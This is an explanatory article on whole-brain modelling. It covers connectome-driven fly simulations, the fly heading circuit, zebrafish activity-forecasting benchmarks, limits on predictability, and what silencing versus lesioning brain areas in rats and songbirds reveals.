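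where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, τₘ is 20 milliseconds and τₛ is 5. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. Each incoming spike then changes g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection, upward or downward depending on the sender's predicted transmitter. The researchers took everything except the 0.275 from earlier work. By these equations, a resting neuron fires in response to a single spike only if that spike arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses. Most neurons therefore need several inputs at nearly the same time.

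The researchers first tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

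They then simulated the stimulation of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, one at a time, and predicted which would make MN9 fire. In living flies they stimulated the same types with light and watched for an extended proboscis:

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

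The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting no extension every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%, so the model's positive predictions are more informative than its overall accuracy. Ten of its 11 positive predictions were correct, and it identified ten of the 14 types that produced extension.

Some of the model's other predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food with a little salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons have direct synapses onto the same cell, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and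 calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, which a researcher looking only at the direct connections would have missed.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the large screen of cell types. Many of the failures occurred because no neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it, so stimulating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. In a real fly, the inhibitory cell type Phantom makes the proboscis extend, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron that is normally active. The model also missed the effect of the cell type Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the cells were silent, so Usnea may act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

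Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model to predict absolute firing rates accurately, and later work supports their caution. On the FlyWire map, sugar input at 200 spikes per second makes MN9 fire more than 90 times per second. When Minnick and colleagues used the same equations and settings on the BANC map, MN9 fired 1.9 times per second.

Muñoz Arias also tested how much of the wiring the feeding response requires. In both of the newer maps, MN9 kept firing when connections were moved to different cells of the same type. It fell silent, or nearly so, when each neuron kept its connections but the synapse counts were swapped among them. This response therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but little on which individual cells within a type connect.

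### The compass

A working model can still leave the computation unexplained, as the simulated processor did. For the fly's compass, researchers did identify the computation, and they had a theory of it before they had the data.

In 1995 William Skaggs, James Knierim and colleagues proposed a model of how a rat keeps track of its heading. In their model, neurons form a ring, one for each direction, with a single "bump" of activity at the current heading. Neurons near each other on the ring excite one another, and inhibition suppresses activity elsewhere, so the bump sustains itself. Two other groups of neurons receive input from the ring about the bump's position, along with a signal about turning. One group sends activity back to the ring slightly clockwise of where it came from, and the other slightly anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one group becomes more active than the other and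 moves the bump.

A simplified equation shows why this adds up turns. Let a(θ) be the activity of the neuron at angle θ:

τ da(θ)/dt = −a(θ) + r a(θ − δ) + l a(θ + δ)

The first term makes the activity fade. The second is the clockwise group, which copies the bump forward by a small angle δ with strength r, and the third is the other group, which copies it backward with strength l. If r and l add up to 1, the copies replace what fades. If the two are equal, the bump stays in place. If they differ, it moves at a speed of approximately

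(r − l) δ / τ

Suppose that δ is 10 degrees and τ is 0.02 seconds, and that the fly turns clockwise at 100 degrees per second. The bump keeps pace if the turning signal sets r to 0.6 and l to 0.4. After half a second it has moved 50 degrees. If the fly then turns back at 30 degrees per second for one second, r falls to 0.47, l rises to 0.53, and the bump moves back 30 degrees. The bump is now 20 degrees from its start, which equals the fly's net turn. The equation leaves out the inhibition that keeps a real bump from spreading.

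In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in flies. They filmed neurons in a ring-shaped part of the brain while a fly walked on a ball with its head held still. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned. It followed visual landmarks, but in darkness it still moved when the fly turned and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

This recording alone did not prove the theory, because the bump might have followed a heading calculated by another circuit. In 2017 two teams described neurons that connect to the ring with the offsets the theory requires, one set for each direction of turn. Jonathan Green and colleagues showed that stimulating these neurons shifted the bump as predicted, and that without the neurons' output the bump could not properly track the fly's heading in the dark. The same year, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a bump at a new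 place on the ring. The old bump disappeared and the circuit maintained the new one. A feedforward chain like the one Qian and colleagues simulated would have lost the new position once the activity reached the end of the chain. Electron microscopy later confirmed many of the synapses the theory requires.

As with the crab's stomach rhythm, researchers could identify the mechanism without knowing the exact properties of every neuron or the strength of every connection. Minnick and colleagues cite a spiking model of the circuit that produced a stable, moving bump over a wide range of parameters. The anatomy also made the mechanism easier to identify than usual, because neurons that represent neighbouring directions lie next to each other in a visible ring.

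### A fly brain in a simulated body

In early 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress.

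The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model attached, and the body was an existing physical simulation with 87 joints. The program passed signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds, but it used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. The team chose by hand how strongly these neurons would affect steering and speed. Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies produced the walking. The visual model had so little effect on behaviour that Eon Systems describes its activity as "decorative".

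The account reports no comparison with a scrambled connectome, which would show whether the fly's wiring mattered. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Brunton and colleagues had just demonstrated this problem. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it an "embodied model".

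Other projects train networks wired like the connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller with the fly's pattern of connections but without synapse counts or transmitters. After training by trial and error, it could make a simulated fly move in several ways. This shows that the pattern is a usable starting point for learning, but not that a real fly uses it the same way. After the release of MaleCNS, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined those with available code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, which played the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had learned only one track and made little use of vision.

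Minnick and colleagues ran BANC without training it, using the settings of Shiu and colleagues and, at first, no body. They wrote down in advance what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways whose effects in flies are known. Seven passed. Pathways onto identified neurons generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the target's input. One failure was the escape circuit, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre should make the fly jump. In a real fly, the giant fibre drives the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through gap junctions, which the map lacks. The simulated pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute for them.

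They then put the network in a body and had it search for 32 sources of odour among obstacles. It reached 95% of them, while a network with the same number of connections per neuron but different partners reached only 18%. This is a much better test than a video, but a hand-written rule calculated each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplied only the "valence", a number that set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the odour. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison tests this number and does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

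Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment to see how much the rule contributed. The rebuilt fly found 22.8 sources on average, fewer than the original but far more than the 6.2 found with a scrambled network. With the rule switched off, the rebuilt fly found 1.9, no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the valence fixed at 1, the real network found 23.5 sources and the scrambled one 22.9. The real wiring therefore helped by producing a strong positive valence in response to odour, and the navigation came from the rule.

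Muñoz Arias also ran both newer maps in simulated bodies and recorded which behaviours arose without such help. Sugar made the simulated fly extend its proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But the networks could not hold the body upright, coordinate six legs or keep the fly stable in flight. They may have failed because the maps lack the necessary connection strengths or chemical signals, or because the simulated body was inaccurate.

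In November 2026, researchers presented a model from the Janelia Research Campus that can be tested more directly against recordings from living flies. 许 reports that the team connected a map of the nerve cord to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors, and combined it with machine learning. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to the recordings. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. Walking alone would be weak evidence for the model, because Brunton's worm network could also walk. Training the legs to move is much less likely to produce a match with recordings from the same neurons in real flies, so that match is stronger evidence.

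## The zebrafish larva: forecasting the activity of a whole brain

Researchers based the fly models on a wiring diagram and checked them against recordings of a few cell types at a time. For the larva of the zebrafish, a small freshwater fish, they have the recordings but not yet a finished wiring diagram. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can film most of its brain while the fish reacts to what it sees. Researchers use these films to test how well past brain activity predicts future activity. Their forecasts beat simple guesses, but often not by much. Work on a simulated fish, whose circuit researchers know completely, also shows that a model can forecast activity almost perfectly while having the wrong connections.

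### Two hours in one fish

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides a recording of one larva and a benchmark, a fixed test on which anyone can compare forecasting methods. The researchers paralysed the six-day-old fish, held its head still and projected moving patterns beneath it. Electrodes on its tail picked up the signals it produced when it tried to swim. In some parts of the experiment, software used these signals to move the pattern backwards, as if the fish were swimming forwards.

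A sheet of laser light swept through the brain, and a camera took 72 images at different depths every 914 milliseconds. Two hours of recording produced 7,879 frames. Software found 71,721 probable neurons in them, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate to be 70 to 80% of the total. The calcium indicator was in the neurons' nuclei, where calcium changes especially slowly. The recording therefore blurs the spiking, which can be about a hundred times faster than the frame rate.

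The experiment had nine conditions. In one, the feedback from swimming switched between two strengths every 30 seconds, and the fish adjusted how hard it swam. In another, swimming had no effect on the pattern for 15 minutes. Others used flashes, moving dots or rotating stripes, and in one the projector was off.

The task is to forecast the next 32 frames, or about 29 seconds. A model receives either the previous four frames (a short context, under four seconds) or the previous 256 (a long context, nearly four minutes). It may also use information about the stimulus, including what the fish is about to see. For eight of the nine conditions, the researchers used 70% of the recording to train models, 10% to choose between them and 20% to test them. They used the ninth condition, in which the left and right halves of the view turned light or dark, only for testing.

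### Measuring a forecast

The benchmark scores forecasts by their mean absolute error. For forecasts made h frames ahead, this is

MAE(h) = (1 / TN) Σₜ Σₙ |âₙ(t + h) − aₙ(t + h)|

where aₙ is the recorded activity of neuron n, âₙ is the forecast, N is the number of neurons and T is the number of starting times t. Activity here means how much brighter the neuron is than its usual level, as a fraction of that level.

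A low error can be misleading when neurons are mostly quiet. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 in two frames out of ten and 0 in the rest. A model that always predicts 0 has a mean error of 0.2, while one that always predicts the true average of 0.2 has an error of 0.32. The first model therefore scores better, even though it misses every burst of activity. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that mean error captures little about how activity is distributed, and suggest adding measures of whether forecasts fluctuate as real activity does.

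Because of such problems, a forecast's error needs a baseline for comparison. Lueckmann and colleagues defined two naive baselines that require no training. The mean baseline averages each neuron's recent activity and predicts that the neuron will stay at that average. Most stimuli occurred several times, so the stimulus baseline predicts each neuron's average activity at the same point in earlier repetitions, without using the brain's recent activity.

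### Modest gains over guessing

Lueckmann and colleagues tested five kinds of model: a simple linear one, three neural networks for forecasting time series, and a network that works directly on the video. Averaged over the conditions, most of them beat both baselines. But with a short context of four seconds, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the last of the 32 steps, half a minute ahead. At that range, knowing what the fish would be seeing was often more useful than knowing its recent brain activity. The stimulus baseline did especially well for flashes, turning and rotation.

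Forecasts of the later steps improved with a long context, and the stimulus baseline was no longer competitive. Some of this improvement may come from the experiment's design, because many of the stimuli repeat about every 64 frames. A context of 256 frames can contain several earlier cycles, which a model can learn to continue.

More surprisingly, the models gained little from combining information from different neurons. One network forecast each neuron's activity from that neuron's own past, using the same rule for all 71,721 neurons. With a long context, it did about as well as a network that could combine information across neurons. Giving another model each neuron's position did not help either.

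This does not mean that the neurons have little effect on one another. Signals can cross many synapses in the 914 milliseconds between frames, so a neuron's own recent activity may already reflect much of what other neurons sent it. There is also too little data to determine which neurons affect which others. A linear model that predicted one neuron's activity from that of all the others would need more than 71,000 weights, but the training data contain fewer than 5,600 frames. As with the three neurons in the first section, many different sets of weights would fit equally well.

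Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, showed that other neurons do carry some useful information. With a short context, the error of their video model, the one in the benchmark, was about 8 percentage points lower one frame ahead than that of the best model that used each neuron's extracted activity. To find out why, they replaced all the pixels of each cell with the cell's average brightness, which left the error unchanged at 0.0267. When they then randomly swapped the activity of different cells, so that neighbours in the video were no longer neighbours in the brain, the error rose to 0.0272. The model had therefore been using relationships between cells, but losing them raised the error by only about 2%.

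Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, found a similar result in other recordings. Their model forecasts the next 16 frames in zebrafish, mice and worms, or about 3 to 15 seconds depending on the recording. It combines a rule for each neuron's own past with a summary of the whole population's activity. For single neurons, the summary raised the score from 0.417 to 0.429 in one set of zebrafish and lowered it from 0.254 to 0.251 in another. It helped more when the model forecast 512 patterns of activity shared by many neurons, raising the scores from 0.370 to 0.440 and from 0.417 to 0.525.

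These scores measure improvement over a baseline that copies the last frame:

score = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of copying)

Copying is an easy baseline to beat over long periods. If a neuron's later activity is unrelated to its current activity, copying has twice the squared error of predicting the neuron's average. A model that always predicts the average then scores 0.5 without forecasting any changes in activity. The single-neuron scores were 0.429 when the 16 frames covered about 8 seconds and 0.251 when they covered about 15, so they are weak evidence that the model can forecast that far ahead.

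Researchers disagree about whether recordings from other fish help a model forecast one fish's brain activity. Immer and colleagues first trained their video model on recordings from two or eight other larvae. This did not improve its forecasts, but adding about 14% more data from the same fish did. They suspect that differences in signal and noise between recordings explain the result. Duan and colleagues found that training one model on many animals helped, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution against generalizing from the one failure.

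### Later models

AI systems have since improved on the hand-designed models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. On the zebrafish benchmark, the system's first search produced a model that combines each neuron's recent activity with a learned "global brain state" and a description of each neuron. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports that this model had an error of 0.0176 when predicting one frame ahead from a short context, compared with 0.0182 for the video model. Bicker's own AI system matched the video model's error with less than a 190th of the computing power.

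The best of these results lowers the error by about 3%, and the search that found it rewarded only low error. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimizing a predictive model from discovering a causal mechanism.

Another approach adds sensory input and behaviour. Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, trained a model on several larvae and tested it on one left out of training. The model receives the stimulus and about four seconds of activity, and predicts how likely each neuron is to spike. Its mean absolute error was below 0.02, but this can't be compared with the benchmark's error because the data and the predicted quantity differ. It is also hard to judge without a naive baseline, since a model that always predicted almost no spiking would have a low error if spikes are rare. A second network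 predicted the fish's behaviour from its brain activity, with an average correlation of 0.42.

The researchers then searched for activity patterns that would make this second network predict new behaviours. They suggest using such simulated experiments to choose which neurons to stimulate in real fish. Stimulating those neurons would test the model much more strongly than forecasting does, because stimulation can produce activity that never occurs in the training data.

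### How far ahead can anyone see?

Repeated stimuli make a brain easier to forecast, so spontaneous activity, which no stimulus drives, is a harder test. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, used recordings of such activity in mouse cortex. The camera took 35 images a second in five sessions of about 25 minutes. It did not resolve single neurons, and the researchers averaged the signal over each of four large regions. They compared 12 forecasting models with two baselines, one that repeated the last value and one that predicted the average of past values.

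The forecasts were most reliable within one second and remained informative for about 1.5 seconds. After that, even the best model did no better than stating the average and usual spread of the training data. None of the models predicted certain large fluctuations. Lu and colleagues leave open whether the limit comes from the models or from the brain. All 12 models used only the past activity of the region they were forecasting, so adding information from other regions or from the mouse's movements might allow useful forecasts further ahead.

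Forecasts stayed useful 20 times as long for the fish as for the mouse, but this ratio is not a reliable comparison of how predictable their brains are. The benchmark fish saw repeated stimuli, its calcium signal was slower, and the studies use different standards for a useful forecast.

### Noise, missing inputs and chaos

Even a perfect model of a brain would make some errors, because parts of the brain are random. A synapse releases neurotransmitter for only some of the spikes that reach it. Suppose a neuron contacts another through ten release sites, each with a 0.3 probability of responding to a spike. On average three sites respond, but the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a spike's effect can vary widely and would remain uncertain even if we knew every earlier spike.

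Other errors have causes that the recording misses. Lueckmann and colleagues list uncontrolled smells, sounds and touch, as well as neuromodulators and slow changes in neurons' excitability. The microscope also missed cells on the underside of the brain. Recording more would reduce these errors, but not those caused by randomness at the synapses. Nobody knows how much of the benchmark's remaining error is unavoidable, because the fish saw each stimulus too few times for researchers to estimate a noise ceiling.

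A system can also be unpredictable without any randomness. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations. If the error in the initial measurement is δ₀ and errors double every d seconds, the error after t seconds is

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

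Better measurement therefore extends the forecast only a little. Suppose errors double every 0.4 seconds. If the initial error is a hundredth of Δ, the forecast lasts 0.4 × log₂ 100, or about 2.7 seconds. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only 0.4 × log₂ 10, or about 1.3 seconds. Random events at synapses also keep introducing small errors, which then grow. Once the measurement error is smaller than these, reducing it further adds almost nothing to the forecast.

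Some evidence suggests that the cortex amplifies small disturbances in this way. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, Michael London and colleagues (2010) studied the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers. They measured how much the input from one synapse raises a neuron's chance of firing. They multiplied this by the number of cells a neuron contacts, and estimated that one added spike causes about 28 more spikes in the cells that neuron contacts. They also detected a rise in the surrounding network's firing after a single spike. They concluded that the exact timing of spikes is mostly noise, and that the cortex probably relies on firing rates.

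Theory had predicted such sensitivity. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky (1996) analyzed large networks in which strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. In these networks, a small change soon alters which neurons fire and when, but the average firing rate stays stable because inhibition rises and falls with excitation. Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Sompolinsky (2010) found that a strong enough periodic external input could suppress chaos in a randomly connected model network. This may be one reason activity driven by a stimulus is easier to forecast than spontaneous activity.

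None of this establishes that chaos limits the forecasts in fish or mice. The rat experiment concerned single spikes in one area of cortex, while the fish recordings blur spikes over a second or more. Nor is the way forecasts get worse evidence of chaos, because a simple noisy system behaves similarly. Suppose that the activity x in each frame is a fraction φ of the previous frame's activity plus new random noise. The expected squared error of the best possible forecast, h frames ahead, is

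σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)

where σ² is the ordinary variance of the activity. With φ = 0.97 and 35 frames a second, the error reaches 88% of its maximum after one second and 96% after 1.5 seconds. This is close to the horizon that Lu and colleagues found, although the system is not chaotic at all. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need to disturb the brain slightly and see whether the disturbance grows.

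The average activity of many neurons can be predictable even when the activity of each neuron is not. If 10,000 neurons fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates only a hundredth as much as each one does, but fluctuations that the neurons share do not cancel. Lu and colleagues used signals that averaged over very many neurons, which should have removed most of the effect of individual spikes and synapses. Unless better models can predict it, the variation that remained unpredictable after 1.5 seconds probably came from changes that affected many neurons at once, such as shifts in the mouse's alertness or movement.

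Researchers may know a system's mechanism even if they can forecast its behavior only a short time ahead. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere well but cannot forecast the weather a month ahead. Conversely, the stimulus baseline can forecast activity in a fish's brain half a minute ahead without containing any mechanism.

### A simulated fish with a known circuit

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* tests whether good forecasts lead to the right mechanism by using a simulated larva, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip. The larva has two cameras for eyes and a jointed body that swims in simulated water. When stripes drift past, it turns and swims with them, as real larvae do to hold their position in a current.

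The part of its circuit that the models had to forecast has 36 units in three layers. Eight units in the first layer respond to motion in particular directions. They feed 24 units that combine the two eyes, which in turn feed four units that control speed and turning. The activity h of a first-layer unit follows

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t − 1) + α s(t)

where s is the visual input and each step lasts one millisecond. The value of α is 0.01 when the fish rests and 0.002 while it swims, so the units respond five times more slowly to motion that the fish causes itself. The 24 units of the second layer have no memory, and their activity depends only on the first layer at the same moment.

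The researchers recorded 400,000 steps under four patterns of motion. They trained and tested models on three of the patterns and reserved the fourth to see whether the models would work on a new pattern. Each forecast covered 256 steps, about a quarter of a second.

They first tested the true circuit as a forecasting model. With the visual input supplied, its error was as low as the computer's rounding allowed. Without the input, it did worse than a baseline that repeated the last value, because activity in the circuit fades unless something drives it. For example, if steady motion holds a resting unit at 0.5, the true equation without the input predicts that the unit's activity will fall to 0.5 × 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.04, by the end of the forecast. But the motion continues and the activity stays at 0.5, as the baseline predicts. A researcher who ranked models by their error without the input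 would therefore have discarded the correct one.

### Accurate forecasts from the wrong connections

The researchers then had a language model write forecasting programs, this time with the visual input and a record of when the fish was swimming. The system tried up to 500 programs in each search and kept improving the promising ones. On familiar patterns of motion, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than the error of standard forecasting methods.

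A second search also received information about the circuit's structure. This included a table showing which first-layer units connect to which second-layer units, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. The best programs from the two searches compare as follows:

| Measure (lower is better) | Without structural information | With structural information |
|---|---|---|
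| Forecast error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Forecast error, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in the response to a pulse, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in the response to a pulse, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Activity runs from 0 to 1, so both programs were nearly perfect on familiar motion. On the new pattern, the error of the program without structural information was about 2,800 times larger than on familiar motion. The researchers measured that program's connections by calculating how a slight change in each unit would affect every other unit one step later. The program had largely missed the connections from the first layer to the second and relied on connections among the second-layer units, which do not exist in the circuit.

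Such connections can still produce good forecasts. A second-layer unit's activity changes little from one millisecond to the next, so a program can predict it from the layer's past activity instead of from the visual signals that drive it. This works as long as the units keep varying together as they did during training.

The best program was unusually poor on new motion. The 50 best programs found without structural information had a median error of 0.008 on new motion, which was still almost 28 times the median for the programs found with that information. Their connections were almost all equally wrong, with a median error of 7.58 compared with 0.34 for the other group, so choosing a different accurate program would not have solved the problem.

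The program with structural information recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths. This is encouraging for connectomics, because electron microscopy mostly fails to show these properties. It also agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that wiring and activity together can reveal what neither does alone.

But the search received more than a wiring diagram. It was also given the order of the three layers, the visual signal that drives each first-layer unit, and the fact that swimming changes how those units respond. Its instructions also specified that the second layer has no memory, which ruled out the false connections that the other programs had relied on. A connectome would supply some of this information, but it would not show that a group of neurons lacks memory. The experiment did not test which of these hints mattered most.

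The simulated recording was also far better than any real one because it covered every unit being forecast and all their input, without measurement noise. In the worm, researchers fitted the signs and strengths of known connections to real measurements. Randi and colleagues found poor agreement, but another team found good agreement. The simulated fish shows that the method can recover a mechanism from wiring and activity in a small, fully observed circuit, but not how much missing data the method can tolerate.

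### Testing this in the real fish

After recording the activity of the fish in the benchmark, researchers imaged its brain with an electron microscope, at a resolution that shows individual synapses. The images contain about 190,000 cell bodies, not all of them from neurons. By 2025, a preliminary alignment had matched about 45,000 cells to the recording, and experts were still correcting the traced wiring. The fish was the first vertebrate to have both its brain-wide activity and its complete brain structure recorded.

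*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* recommends changing the task once this map is ready. The connectome should show which neurons receive signals from the senses. Models could then take the recorded activity of those neurons as input and predict the rest of the brain, without having to predict what the fish will see, smell or feel. The paper also recommends ranking models mainly by how they perform on new stimuli or after perturbations because, in the simulated fish, errors on familiar stimuli did not reveal wrong connections.

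The frame rate may still be an obstacle. The simulated fish's first-layer units respond to motion over about a tenth of a second, and the second layer follows immediately. In the real recording, frames are about 0.9 seconds apart, so a signal could travel from the eyes to the units that control swimming before the next image. A model could then have difficulty distinguishing a direct connection from a chain of several neurons, even with the wiring to narrow the possibilities. Wang and colleagues' voltage recordings in larvae are fast enough to follow such a signal, but they miss most of the neurons.

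## Songbirds and rodents: what silencing a brain area shows

In the simulated fish, programs forecast activity almost perfectly while relying on the wrong connections. To distinguish such programs from ones that rely on the right connections, researchers need to change a brain's activity as well as record it. A lesion permanently destroys a brain area. Drugs such as muscimol, which activates receptors for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, silence an area for minutes to hours. Optogenetics uses light to excite or silence neurons with millisecond precision.

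Experiments on rats and songbirds show that briefly silencing a brain area can ruin a skill that survives the area's removal. So when an animal loses a skill while an area is silent, researchers can be wrong to conclude, as they often do, that the area helps to produce the skill.

### A skill that survives without motor cortex

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol into the motor cortex that controls the preferred paw in five of the rats. Their movements became disordered, and far fewer attempts came within 20% of the correct interval (560 to 840 milliseconds). Two of the five later received larger volumes and then made only a few single presses, earning no rewards.

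These results suggest that motor cortex produces the skill, but an accident cast doubt on this. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who supervised the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, then decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later the rat could still press the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the damage. Risa Kawai and colleagues (2015), in the same laboratory, also found that rats kept the skill after their motor cortex was destroyed.

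Otchy and colleagues estimate that the drug directly affected a far smaller volume of tissue than the lesions did, so its greater disruptive effect did not come from reaching more tissue. Exciting motor cortex with flashes of light also disrupted the lever presses in five other rats, even though the flashes caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest.

### A song that survives without Nif

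The researchers repeated the comparison in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. A male zebra finch learns one courtship song, built from a fixed sequence of syllables called a motif. The sequence depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives excitatory input from another area, Nif.

The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were similar to those before the lesion. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs lost their structure and resembled the babble of young birds, or of adults without HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

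HVC could still have failed because it suddenly lost its input from Nif. To test this, the researchers recorded HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity when they weren't singing fell sharply, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours (if the recovery is exponential, about 63% of the lost activity returns in that time). Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but by the second day their song was back to normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during song matched its old pattern about as closely as recordings from different days usually match each other.

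Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC's neurons adjusted to the missing input. Many neurons become more excitable after firing too little, a process called homeostatic regulation. The researchers simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next, with extra excitation from Nif. Suppose a neuron needs 10 units of input to fire and receives 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 8, and the song may stop there. If the neuron's threshold gradually falls to 7.5, 8 units are enough. A drug that acts for an hour or so leaves little time for this adjustment.

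The simulated chain also ran more slowly after losing Nif and often stopped early, until the neurons adjusted. Real birds showed both effects after the lesion and recovered within days. This supports the explanation, although the researchers could not exclude other mechanisms. The evidence for the rats is weaker because nobody had worked out which circuits below the cortex produce the lever presses.

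### When another area takes over

Recovery after a lesion can also mean that the area produced the behaviour and another area then took over. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes this ambiguity as a general problem with lesions.

Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, found a clear case of such a takeover. They trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. On some trials, they used optogenetics to silence a frontal area in one hemisphere for one second. This area mainly controls eye movements towards the opposite side. On the first day, the mice made the movement within that second in 7% of the silenced trials and 40% of the others. After about six days, they did so in 45% of the silenced trials and 53% of the others.

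The matching area in the other hemisphere had changed in the meantime. Among 190 neurons that preferred one direction before or after training, the number preferring the impaired movement rose from 18 to 69. When the researchers silenced this second area as well, the impairment returned. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, describes a similar case involving two areas that control eye movements in monkeys and other primates. Permanently losing either area causes only a temporary impairment, but losing both causes a lasting one.

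The mice in this experiment kept practising while one area was silent. Otchy and colleagues chose skills that animals do not practise by accident, and both the rats and the birds with toxin lesions regained their individual movements or songs without practice. A new circuit would be unlikely to reproduce these without relearning them. The finch recordings also show that HVC itself regained its old activity.

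Other inputs to HVC might still have replaced Nif. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (Trusel, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by destroying Nif, two other areas that send excitatory input to HVC, and a fourth area involved in song, all in the same birds. The song deteriorated briefly and then recovered. So none of these areas can have been replacing the others, though HVC still received input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

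### Being needed and having a role

Otchy and colleagues distinguish two ways a behaviour can depend on a brain area. An instructive area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. A permissive area only has to be active for other circuits to work. Suddenly silencing either kind of area can produce the same result.

An area's role can also change with time. Rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task, but not to perform it once they have learned it. Nif likewise helps young birds learn their song by imitation. A lesion in a trained adult would not reveal either role.

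Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish more generally between a part's causal relevance and its causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its causal role is the operation it performs. An impairment after silencing shows that a part is relevant but not what its role is, as with the transistors that stopped a video game when disabled. The size of the impairment also depends on how the rest of the system reacts, and artificial networks, like brains, can partly compensate for a disabled part. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part is thought to perform, then predicting where and when a perturbation should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

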